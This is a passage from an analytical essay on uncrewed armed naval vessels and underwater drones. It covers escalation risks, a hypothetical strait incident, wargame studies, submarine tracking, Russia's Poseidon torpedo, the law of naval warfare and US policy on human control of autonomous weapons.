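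The attacks in port have a simpler explanation than autonomous targeting. The attackers knew where the target was and had days or longer to choose it, so they did not need software to make the choice. Only the defenders were short of time. None of these attacks involved the harder case of an underwater vehicle searching for a moving ship while out of contact. Success against moored ships is therefore poor evidence that software could safely choose a target in that case.

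## How encounters at sea could escalate, including to nuclear war

Most of the attacks described so far took place during wars. A drone's mistake could also start a war that neither government wants, if their navies are still at peace. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions between countries. They distinguish two kinds of unwanted escalation. Accidental escalation happens when a state does something it didn't mean to do, perhaps because a weapon malfunctions or an officer makes an error. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but crosses a line it didn't know the other side had drawn.

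### From an ambiguous contact to a crisis

Suppose navies A and B are patrolling a disputed strait. At 02:00 one of A's armed USVs detects a small craft turning towards it. The craft is one of B's uncrewed survey boats, which has turned to avoid a fishing net. A's USV normally has a human on the loop, but its satellite link has been down for ten minutes, and its designers programmed it to defend itself if it lost contact. The USV fires at 02:01 and sinks the survey boat.

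B has an armed USV two miles away, programmed to return fire at any group that attacks B's vessels. A crewed patrol ship is sailing with A's boat, so B's software treats it as part of the group. B's missile hits the ship at 02:02 and kills four sailors. At 02:10 the ship's captain reports an unprovoked attack, which is what it looked like from the bridge. A's head of government hears this at 03:15. Nobody in A's capital knows yet that A fired first, because the record is aboard a boat that is still out of contact.

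A's shot was accidental because the software mistook a survey boat for an attacker. B's reply was inadvertent escalation. Its officers did order their boats to return fire, but they wrote the order with other drones in mind and never considered that people might be sailing alongside one.

A's leaders can take hours or days to decide what to do, but they will be responding to the deaths of four sailors and a false account of what caused them. Early accounts are often false, as the first American account of Flight 655 was.

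Either navy could have prevented the deaths. Navy A could have programmed its boat to hold fire when it had no communications link, at the risk of losing the boat, and Navy B could have limited its reply to the vessel that fired.

The delay could be much longer with an uncrewed underwater vehicle. If one had advance authorisation to attack, torpedoed a ship and stayed submerged, the government that sent it might not find out for days. That government could deny responsibility in good faith, while the other side recovered fragments of the torpedo and concluded that the denial was a lie.

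### The glider that China seized in 2016

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. USNS Bowditch, a survey ship with a civilian crew, was nearby to collect the glider, and her crew radioed to ask for it back. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships. China returned the glider within a week, and nobody fired a shot.

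The incident is some evidence that seizing an uncrewed vehicle is less provocative than seizing a crewed one. Had the Chinese sailors boarded Bowditch, China would have been holding American citizens, and a week of diplomatic messages would have been much harder to sustain. The incident is also some evidence that uncrewed vehicles are more tempting targets, since the Chinese ship took the glider and left Bowditch alone, though it was in plain view.

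Incidents could become more frequent but individually less dangerous, so the overall risk depends on the size of each change. Suppose an attack on an uncrewed vehicle is a fifth as likely to lead to fighting as an attack on a crewed one. The total risk would fall by 40% if such attacks happened three times as often, but would double if they happened ten times as often. One seizure isn't enough to estimate either number, and governments may not announce every vehicle they lose.

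An attacker may also be wrong about whether anyone is aboard. A captain who fired on a large, nominally unmanned vessel, intending to send a message without hurting anyone, could kill engineers who happened to be on it.

An underwater glider's readings of temperature and salinity help oceanographers, but they also help a navy predict how sound will travel and so where a submarine could hide. A government that keeps missile submarines nearby may see even a cheap scientific glider as part of an effort to find them.

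Two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, ran a tabletop game about encounters with Chinese drones, which Breaking Defense covered. The resulting report argues that the existing rules of the road are inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable when nobody is aboard.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

In a wargame, people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and researchers study their choices. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published by the American research organisation RAND in 2020, used a wargame with AI and autonomous forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also attributed the escalation to differences between machine decisions and human understanding, and to people's lack of experience with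 such systems.

The game suggested that crewed forces may be better at deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent by threatening severe retaliation. A likely reason is that an attacker knows sinking a ship with 200 people aboard would almost certainly bring retaliation, but can hope to sink a drone boat without a response, much as China could hope to take the glider without one.

However, replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones did not necessarily make a commitment look weaker to allies. Both findings could hold, because an ally may care mostly about how many vessels turn up to help, while an opponent may pay more attention to whose lives are at stake. If so, a navy that sent drones in place of a frigate could reassure its ally without deterring its enemy, and might not find this out until the enemy acted.

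To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. If one side announces that its boats will now fire without human approval, the other can no longer count on a nervous operator at headquarters to hold back.

This is a poor way to send a message at sea. B can't see a software setting, so A has to announce it, and B may think A is bluffing. If B believes A, it has a reason to put its own boats on the same setting. Meanwhile, A can no longer hold back if a contact turns out to be a survey boat. The signal was meant to prevent an attack, but it would remove the people who might have stopped the chain of events in the strait.

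RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals of de-escalation, which would make a crisis harder to calm. A captain who wants to avoid a fight might turn away, slow down and point the guns at the deck, and another captain would probably understand. Software that tracks only position and speed would record a change of course, which could equally be the start of an attack from another direction.

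One exploratory war game can support the conclusion that experienced people given fast autonomous forces can end up in a worse conflict than they intended. It can also help planners find ways this could happen that they had missed. It can't show how often this would happen, because it is one run of one scenario, and different players might have acted differently. The result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how fast the machines react and how often they make mistakes. Players know that nobody will die, which could make them bolder than real leaders.

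### A more favourable experiment

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives a more reassuring account. CSIS researchers criticise people who warn of AI-driven escalation for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames without testing their claims. In early 2023 the researchers ran their own games as a randomised experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

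The players advised Green State, a nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, which was also a nuclear power. Researchers split the players at random into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and the other was told this was unknown. Everything else was the same. Without telling the players, the researchers had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis got worse in each of three rounds.

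In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The second round began with a limited missile strike on Orange that also killed four of Green's military advisers. By the third round, Purple had hit Green's airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons and was threatening to use nuclear weapons.

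The two groups did not differ significantly in the overall strength of their first responses or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Most players combined several kinds of pressure, and none relied on military force alone. Both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders. CSIS concludes that AI does not pose risks on its own and is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

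The discussions partly support this. Players wanted to deploy more surveillance to find out what Purple was doing, but worried that Purple's software would misclassify it as preparation for war. They thought such a mistake unlikely because extra surveillance is common and war is rare, so a system trained on past events should predict more surveillance and no war. They also assumed that no senior leader would hand over every decision to an algorithm in a crisis. That seems right about a president's decisions, but doubtful about those of a patrol boat that has lost its communications link.

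The statistics don't fully support the conclusion. With 14 or 15 people in each group, a standard test would reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of AI on escalation. Both groups also faced an opponent that used AI. The experiment compared players who knew about that AI with players who didn't, so it can't show whether a crisis is more dangerous with AI than without it. CSIS itself suggests including an opponent without AI in future games.

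The one significant difference matters for navies that keep their software secret. After Purple's widespread strikes in the third round, players who knew about its AI replied with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". There was a hint of this in the first round too, when 60% of the uninformed group's choices were of middling strength, compared with 36% in the informed group. The uninformed players seem to have been testing what Purple could do.

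The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS's players had time to deliberate and no machine fired a weapon without them, while in RAND's game, trouble arose when autonomous systems acted quickly. In the example in the strait, the CSIS result gives some reason to hope that A's leaders would look for a way to de-escalate at 03:15, but it has little bearing on whether the two boats would have fired at 02:01 and 02:02.

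### How a smaller war could draw in larger powers

A great power could also enter such a chain through somebody else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the danger into stages. For each smaller war, the chance that it becomes a war between great powers is roughly

chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that this creates pressure to escalate × (1 − chance that they calm it down)

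They don't put numbers on these chances, but a small change in the last one could matter a lot. If leaders calm 95 crises out of 100, they fail in five. If automatic weapons and bad information reduced that to 90, the failures would double, although the record would still look good. Kempkey and colleagues note that no proxy war in the Cold War became a war between the superpowers. They credit crisis management, which sometimes barely succeeded and depended on direct communication and having hours to decide. They argue that AI could erode some of these conditions, though they allow that tools for managing crises might help.

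The attack on the Merkury in a Libyan port shows how escalation might begin. For a day, outsiders could only infer who was responsible. If the same boats had hit another country's warship by mistake, that country's government would have had to decide how to respond before it knew who had attacked or whether they had meant to hit its ship.

### Why it is hard to find every missile submarine

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons a country could still use to retaliate after an enemy's attack. Submarines often carry the safest part of it, because an enemy has to find them before it can hit them. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but a government that trusts its submarines to survive doesn't have to decide within that time whether to retaliate. It can wait to see whether a warning of attack is false, since it could still retaliate afterwards.

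Uncrewed vehicles could make missile submarines easier to find by making it cheap to listen in many places at once. Gliders, seabed microphones and sonar boats such as Seahawk could each cover a small area, and software could combine their data. Horowitz and colleagues add that uncrewed vehicles could shadow a missile submarine or attack it.

The size of the ocean makes this very difficult. Suppose a submarine leaves port and travels at 5 knots in an unknown direction. After ten days it could be anywhere within 1,200 nautical miles, ignoring coastlines. If v is its speed, t the time since anyone last located it and r the distance at which a sensor can detect it, the number of sensors needed to cover the whole circle is at least

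N = (vt / r)²

| Detection range of each sensor | Sensors needed after ten days |
|---|---|
| 20 nautical miles | 3,600 |
| 5 nautical miles | 57,600 |
| 1 nautical mile | 1,440,000 |

The true numbers would be higher, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. If each of the 57,600 sensors raised one false alarm a week, the navy would have to check more than 8,000 false alarms a day. Each sensor would also have to report promptly by sound, by cable or by coming to the surface.

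A narrow exit is much easier to watch. Three sensors with a range of 5 nautical miles could cover a strait 30 miles wide. In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues (2026) used a wargame about Taiwan to study long-range underwater drones. They found the drones promising for surveillance before a conflict and for swarming attacks at chokepoints, but vulnerable in the shallow, confined water of the Taiwan Strait. They concluded that large numbers of the drones would be useful but not decisive.

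A navy that detects a submarine leaving port still has to follow it. A UUV at 3 knots falls 2 nautical miles behind a 5-knot submarine every hour, so with a detection range of 5 nautical miles it would lose contact in two and a half hours. Doubling the UUV's speed takes about eight times the power, which would cut the distance it can travel on one battery to a quarter. A nuclear-powered missile submarine doesn't have this limit. A surface vessel could keep up for longer, but the submarine's navy could see it and get in its way.

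An attacker who wanted to avoid retaliation would also have to track all the submarines at the same moment. If it had an independent 90% chance of tracking each of four boats, it would track all four 66% of the time. In the other 34% of cases, at least one boat would survive, and one boat can carry dozens of warheads. The chances may not be independent, though, because a new sensor that could track one submarine might work just as well on the other three.

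Experts disagree about how much AI would help states track each other's retaliatory forces. At a 2017 workshop that Geist and Lohn describe, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make such tracking possible. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because a state could hide its launchers by fooling a learning system with misleading data. At a later workshop, officials and policy experts suggested attacking the sensors and the network that connects them.

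In a crisis, a navy might destroy the drones around its submarine bases only to protect its second-strike force, but the other side could take this as preparation to use that force. An armed UUV hunting ordinary attack submarines might also sink a missile submarine because its software couldn't tell them apart by sound. The navy that sent the UUV would regard the sinking as an ordinary act of war, but the submarine's government could reasonably think that a campaign to destroy its nuclear weapons had begun.

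### Why fear alone could shorten decisions

Geist and Lohn argue that a submarine-tracking system could do harm merely by appearing capable, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A plausible reason is that the threatened government still has submarines it can use but believes it is about to lose them.

Such a government could respond by preparing to launch missiles as soon as it had warning of an attack. Its leaders would then have less than half an hour to decide, when they previously had days. It might also let submarine commanders launch in more circumstances, or automate part of the process. Horowitz and colleagues expect the governments most worried about their second-strike forces to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. They describe Chinese officials as more afraid of missing a real attack than of reacting to a false one, and American officials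 as more worried about false alarms. A warning system tuned to miss no attacks will raise more false alarms, and officials will have less time to check them.

Machines have added to such fears before. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it information that fitted what their leaders already believed, so its results confirmed those beliefs. Soviet fears peaked in 1983 during Able Archer, a NATO exercise, when Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher alert. The program wasn't the source of the fear, but leaders who had trained mostly as engineers seem to have given its numbers extra weight.

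Governments can also misread the steps their rivals take to protect weapons. In a 2014 simulation for the US Department of Defense, the Chinese side moved its DF-31 nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea in reply. The Chinese side then moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea, this time to show resolve, but the American side never detected the move.

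More underwater sensors might have let the American players see that signal. This supports CSIS's argument that better information can calm a crisis, since people who can see what an opponent is doing have less to guess about. But a sensor that shows submarines have moved to the Bohai Sea can also help target them there. The Chinese side would have to judge which use the Americans intended, because the drones would look the same in both cases.

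### Poseidon and its current status

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed UUV, is the clearest example of a government turning to an uncrewed vehicle because it fears for its nuclear deterrent. Russian leaders worry that American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons could together neutralise Russia's missiles. Poseidon would travel underneath those defences. The Barents Observer's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange in a nuclear war, and gives its length as 24 metres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres.

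Russia appears to be still testing Poseidon. In October 2025 President Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for "a certain amount of time", according to The War Zone's *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched*. Janes called the event a separation trial, a test of whether the weapon could leave the submarine properly, and described Poseidon as developmental. Running the reactor for a while is an important step, but it doesn't show that the weapon can cross an ocean and find a harbour.

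The submarines that would carry Poseidon are further along. Belgorod, a converted older submarine that can carry six, entered service in 2022. Khabarovsk, the first submarine Russia has built for the purpose, reportedly began sea trials on 16 August 2026, six years after the navy had first planned to have it in service. It can also carry six and is due to join the Pacific Fleet. Russia began building a sister vessel, Orenburg, in 2025 and plans a third. According to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*, the navy has not yet accepted Khabarovsk. In late October 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng, relaying the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that Poseidon was still being tested. Izvestia's experts expected Khabarovsk to be delivered within one or two years and the first Poseidon patrols to begin before 2030.

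Reported speeds for Poseidon vary widely, but even the highest is slow for a nuclear weapon. The table shows how long Poseidon would take to travel 6,000 kilometres.

| Claimed speed | Where the figure appears | Time for 6,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 km/h | Geist and Lohn | 60 hours |
| 70 knots (130 km/h) | Horowitz and colleagues | 46 hours |
| 100 knots (185 km/h) | El Cronista | 32 hours |

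A ballistic missile covers that distance in under half an hour, but if an American sensor detected Poseidon halfway across, travelling at 100 km/h, the US government would have 30 hours to respond. Poseidon may also be fairly easy to hear at speed. Sutton, the naval analyst who identified the boat at Benghazi, disputes Putin's claim that Poseidon is quiet.

### Recalling a weapon that nobody can reach

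The long journey is dangerous mainly because nobody may be able to call Poseidon back, even after a ceasefire. A receiver for recall orders would help only if the order got through the seawater. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that a vehicle that accepts orders is easier to hack. In the worst case, a third party could seize control and start a war between two other countries. Building the weapon to accept no orders would prevent that attack but also remove any chance of stopping the weapon after launch.

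One of Izvestia's experts said that Poseidon could wait at a fixed place in the sea and start its mission on a signal, so it might not have to cross an ocean after the order to attack. From 100 kilometres offshore it would reach the coast in about an hour, and the target country would lose most of the warning that a slow ocean crossing would give. That country would also have a reason to search for waiting weapons in peacetime and perhaps to remove them, as China removed the glider.

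The signal would be hard to deliver. At a depth of 1,000 metres, the amplitude of even the lowest-frequency radio used for submarines would fall by a factor of about 300 trillion. To receive it, Poseidon would have to wait much nearer the surface or have a cable or an acoustic transmitter close by.

Poseidon's designers would also have to decide what it should do when it stops receiving signals. If it attacks only when it receives a signal, an enemy could disarm it by destroying the transmitter. If it attacks when regular signals stop, a broken cable could start a nuclear war. No public evidence suggests that Russia has chosen the second rule, but the designers have a reason to consider it because Poseidon is built for use after an enemy's first strike.

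A vehicle that waits at sea also blurs the distinction Horowitz and colleagues draw between the platform that launches a nuclear weapon, such as a submarine or a bomber, and the vehicle that delivers it, such as a missile. Platforms have always had people aboard who physically control the weapons, while a missile is launched only after somebody has decided to use it. A waiting Poseidon would be on patrol like a submarine, but with nobody aboard. Ordering it to return home if contact failed would not be a complete safeguard. In 2011 an American stealth drone, which carried no nuclear weapon, came down in Iran, and Iran kept it.

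Some of the more alarming claims about Poseidon's software have little support. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) discusses it alongside the worry that AI will reduce direct human control over nuclear weapons, and a Russian article suggested it could use AI to evade pursuers. Sutton expects its route to be simple and fairly direct, because simple planning is more reliable. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. People would presumably choose a city or a naval base before launch, so navigation errors and outdated orders are probably greater risks than the software picking a target itself.

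They also expect it to add little to Russia's deterrent. It can't reach targets far inland, and a very large warhead would be useless for a limited strike meant to stop a war. It might matter more against ships. Russian leaders who were confident of hitting an aircraft carrier might be more willing to threaten a nuclear strike at sea, which could restrain their opponents or lead them to threaten the same in return.

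Tests carry some risk even if Russia never uses the weapon. According to Asia Times' summary of an article by Maxim Starchak for Carnegie Politika, Russia has no obligation to tell the United States about them. American sensors might therefore detect something large and fast leaving the Arctic when Russia has given no notice of a test. The US government would have a day or two to ask Russia what it was. Russia might truthfully answer that it was a test without a warhead, but might have no way to prove this or to bring the vehicle back.

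## Laws and policies on human control

No treaty deals specifically with uncrewed armed vessels, whether they carry nuclear weapons, like Poseidon, or conventional ones. Older law still applies to them because most of it governs attacks and the people who order them, whatever the weapon. But the states that wrote it assumed that somebody would be there to look at the target, change the plan or pick up survivors.

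### Distinction, proportionality and precautions at sea

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may strike only military objectives. At sea these are mainly enemy warships, but a merchant ship can become one by, for example, carrying troops or sailing in a convoy that warships escort. Hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats and ships that have surrendered keep their protection as long as they stay out of the fighting. Recognising a ship's type therefore helps much less with merchant ships than with warships, because a merchant ship's status can depend on what it is doing. A tanker, for example, may be a lawful target while it is fuelling a fleet but not a week later.

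Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Before sending boats against the Merkury at Benghazi, planners would have had to weigh the advantage of depriving Russia of a modern missile ship against likely deaths on the quay. A camera can count people on a quay, but it cannot measure the value of sinking the ship, which depends on the wider war. A commander can turn the judgement into a rule, such as not attacking when another vessel is within 500 metres. That rule is easy to program, but it protects only vessels that the sensors detect.

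The duty to take precautions is the hardest to meet with a vehicle that is out of contact. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to verify the target, choose weapons that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These detailed rules apply to naval warfare mainly when it could affect civilians on land, as in an attack on a port. For attacks on ships at sea, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" and leaves the rest to customary law, which binds states through their general practice. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles as customary law.

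Using a UUV that cannot be called off is a mistake if a crewed submarine, or a UUV ordered to surface and ask before attacking, could do the same job with less risk to civilians. A navy could argue that nobody neglected a reasonable precaution, because nobody can call off an attack by a submerged UUV. The objection to the choice of weapon is stronger, because the commander makes that choice before launch, with time to think. It loses force if the alternative would have put a crew in serious danger or let the target escape.

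Some older rules are hard to follow without a crew. The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for the shipwrecked. A UUV has no room for survivors, but it could surface and report their position, though this would reveal its own. The London Protocol of 1936 forbids a submarine to sink a merchant ship before putting the people aboard in a place of safety, unless the ship refuses to stop or resists. A UUV can't take people to safety, so it could lawfully attack merchant ships only where an exception applied.

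Navies on both sides broke the London Protocol in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it but did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. Navies may stop obeying a rule during a long war if it puts too many targets off limits.

### Whether a vessel without a crew can be a warship

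Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew" under military discipline. By long custom, only warships and military aircraft may attack, search or capture other vessels in wartime. States developed this rule after they abolished privateering in 1856, so that a government would have to answer for every attack.

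Read literally, Article 29's definition of a warship excludes Seahawk, the US Navy's uncrewed prototype, whenever nobody is aboard. Under the broader reading in the 2022 edition of the US Navy's legal handbook, an officer and crew can command and operate a vessel remotely. The rule's purpose supports this reading, because a government can take responsibility for a boat that its sailors steer from shore.

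The broader view is harder to defend for a UUV that spends two weeks out of contact. An officer wrote its orders and remains responsible for them, so the government can still answer for what the vehicle does. But for those two weeks no disciplined crew is operating it, either on board or remotely. A crewed submarine out of contact still has a captain who can refuse an unlawful attack.

One-way attack boats may not need warship status. A missile isn't a warship, and the legal test applies instead to whoever fires it. By that reasoning, the legality of the Benghazi attack would depend partly on the mothership that the Ukrainians say they used. A marked naval vessel could lawfully launch an attack, but under the traditional rule a disguised merchant ship could not. This question would not arise for boats launched from land.

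In peacetime the definition matters less, because any government ship on non-commercial service is immune from other states' jurisdiction on the high seas. The Pentagon relied on this in 2016, when it called the glider that China had taken a "sovereign immune vessel". But the convention does not define "ship", so states can still disagree about whether a glider small enough for a few people to lift is one.

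### Article 20 and other countries' waters

Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to navigate on the surface and show their flag in the territorial sea. This wording covers uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) even though they have no crew. A navy therefore can't lawfully send a submerged UUV to map the approaches to a foreign port in peacetime. Surfacing would not make the mapping lawful, because ships in innocent passage may not carry out surveys.

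A UUV that has drifted from its estimated position could break this rule without its operators knowing. If a foreign warship ignores a coastal state's rules, the state may order it to leave, but a submerged UUV might be unable to receive the order. The state would then have to tolerate the vehicle, catch it or attack it, possibly without knowing whether anyone is aboard.

Different rules apply in straits that connect one part of the high seas to another. Ships there may travel in their normal mode, which the US and several other navies take to include travelling submerged. A UUV's normal mode is presumably also submerged, if it counts as a ship.

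Article 20 is mainly a peacetime rule and gave Russia no protection at Novorossiysk. The law of neutrality is more relevant to Benghazi, because Libya was not at war with either side. Hague Convention XIII of 1907 forbids hostile acts in neutral waters, so an attack in a Libyan port appears to violate it. But the convention also normally limits a warring state's ships to 24 hours in a neutral port, and the Merkury had been there for several days. Some lawyers hold that a warring state may act if its enemy is misusing a neutral state's waters and the neutral state fails to stop it. Ukraine could make that argument, though others would dispute it. It would make no difference that Ukraine's boats had no crew.

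### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

Another 1907 treaty, Hague Convention VIII, comes closest to limiting weapons that nobody controls. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them no longer controls them. Moored contact mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss. Delegates knew that drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had gone on killing Chinese sailors and fishermen.

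If the one-hour rule applied to armed UUVs, it would rule out most of their missions. At 5 knots, a UUV travels five nautical miles in an hour. On a two-week voyage out of contact, it would have to become harmless after the first hour. The treaty refers to control by the person who laid the mine, so control by onboard software would not easily satisfy it.

However, the rule covers only automatic contact mines, and most armed UUVs do not fit that description.

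| Weapon | How the 1907 rules probably apply |
|---|---|
| UUV that drifts and explodes on contact | As an unanchored mine, with the one-hour limit |
| UUV that searches for a ship and rams it | Most like a torpedo, which must become harmless if it misses |
| UUV that carries torpedoes | To each torpedo once fired, but not to the UUV |
| Hammerhead, a moored mine that fires a torpedo | Not as a contact mine, though the torpedo must become harmless if it misses |

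The torpedo rule offers little guidance on a UUV that is still searching, because a torpedo hits or misses within minutes, while a UUV might search for weeks before doing either.

The delegates adopted the one-hour rule to stop weapons that strike whatever they meet for as long as they float. A UUV that can recognise warships is less indiscriminate, but it can also outlast the war. That is a good reason to require armed UUVs to disarm after a fixed time, but it does not show that the limit should be one hour, which made sense for mines drifting away from the ship that laid them.

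The treaty is also weak because it binds a warring state only if every state in the war has joined, and Russia never did, although many lawyers treat the main rules as customary law. The one-hour limit and the US directive would not apply to a Hammerhead mine laid by a UUV, though the navy would still have to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take precautions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

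The main American policy is an internal Pentagon order, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It took effect on 25 January 2023, replaced the 2012 version and applies to all the armed services. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, adds that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

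The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander who studies the evidence and then authorises a UUV to attack within limits on time and area may have exercised enough judgement. Arms Control Today notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness has a practical purpose, since the right amount of judgement depends on whether the target is a ballistic missile or a fishing boat. The vagueness also makes it hard for an outsider to say that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

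Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel against objects, rather than people, are exempt while an operator supervises them. A gun that shoots down aerial drones clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a gun that fires at small boats does, because a boat is an object with people in it. The armed boat that sank a survey craft in the earlier example would not have qualified during the attack, because its link was down and nobody was supervising it.

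The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, the Pentagon's main check, when the military need is urgent. The U.S. Congress' legislative text *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers, which would at least let overseers see how often the Pentagon skips the review.

Evidence about how the Pentagon follows its own guidance is discouraging, though it concerns a different document, a memo issued in 2021 with six tenets for responsible AI, including "real-time monitoring". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said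 their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. A requirement for human judgement depends on people in such posts to explain to engineers what it means for a particular boat.

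### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action (human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). The chapter adds that faster warfare and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

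The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output, calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement is consistent with the chapter if the official was describing current practice and the chapter a possible future. But neither the doctrine nor the directive would require the Pentagon to continue that practice.

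The revision also has new material on reducing civilian harm. The revision appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope more automation could prevent some such errors, for example by checking a target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person. This is plausible for fixed targets such as ports, but it would do little for ships at sea because maps don't show them.

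On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A UUV in deep water does not meet that definition if it is read strictly. A looser reading would accept monitoring whenever the vehicle comes up to report, and the updated directive could settle which reading applies.

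Another clause requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or modify it without the government's approval. A drone manufacturer therefore could not keep its own switch to stop its boats from attacking. Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon uses, had already clashed with the department by insisting that humans make the final decision to use force. Under the memorandum, the government would decide how much human control to keep.

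The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest known. It may have missed the deadline, or issued a new version without making it public, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Congress might learn of a change before the public does, because a law passed in December 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

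Analysts have already disagreed about what the update should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the rules should treat targeting software as part of the weapon, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. For example, software ashore might pick one ship out of 200, and an operator might send a boat to attack it after a glance at the screen. Although software did most of the choosing, the operator formally selected the target, so the boat may count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Including the software would close that gap, but it would also subject many more systems to a review that the White House wants to speed up.

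### The Senate committee's rules and a new command

On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain it in more detail. According to Arms Control Today, autonomous weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and intervene or stop an attack, send the operator enough data to monitor them, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses in a central repository.

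Records would help after an encounter like the one in the strait, where nobody knew which side had fired first, but only if the navy recovered the boat or the boat had already transmitted them. A one-way attack boat destroys any records it carries, so it must transmit them before it strikes. The repository could be more useful in peacetime, because navies rarely publish their near misses and engineers can learn from incidents such as a boat almost attacking a ferry.

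Supervision is harder to apply underwater. If the bill means that an operator must be able to stop a weapon at any moment, it would ban a UUV that attacks while out of contact. The same UUV would comply if it only needs a stop command that works when there is a link. The second reading seems more likely, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Under that reading, the bill would change little for UUVs that attack while out of contact, which are the hardest to supervise.

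The draft would also put the Pentagon's independent testing office in charge of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. It would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would presumably outlaw an American equivalent of Poseidon that attacked when it stopped receiving regular signals. The draft would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill.

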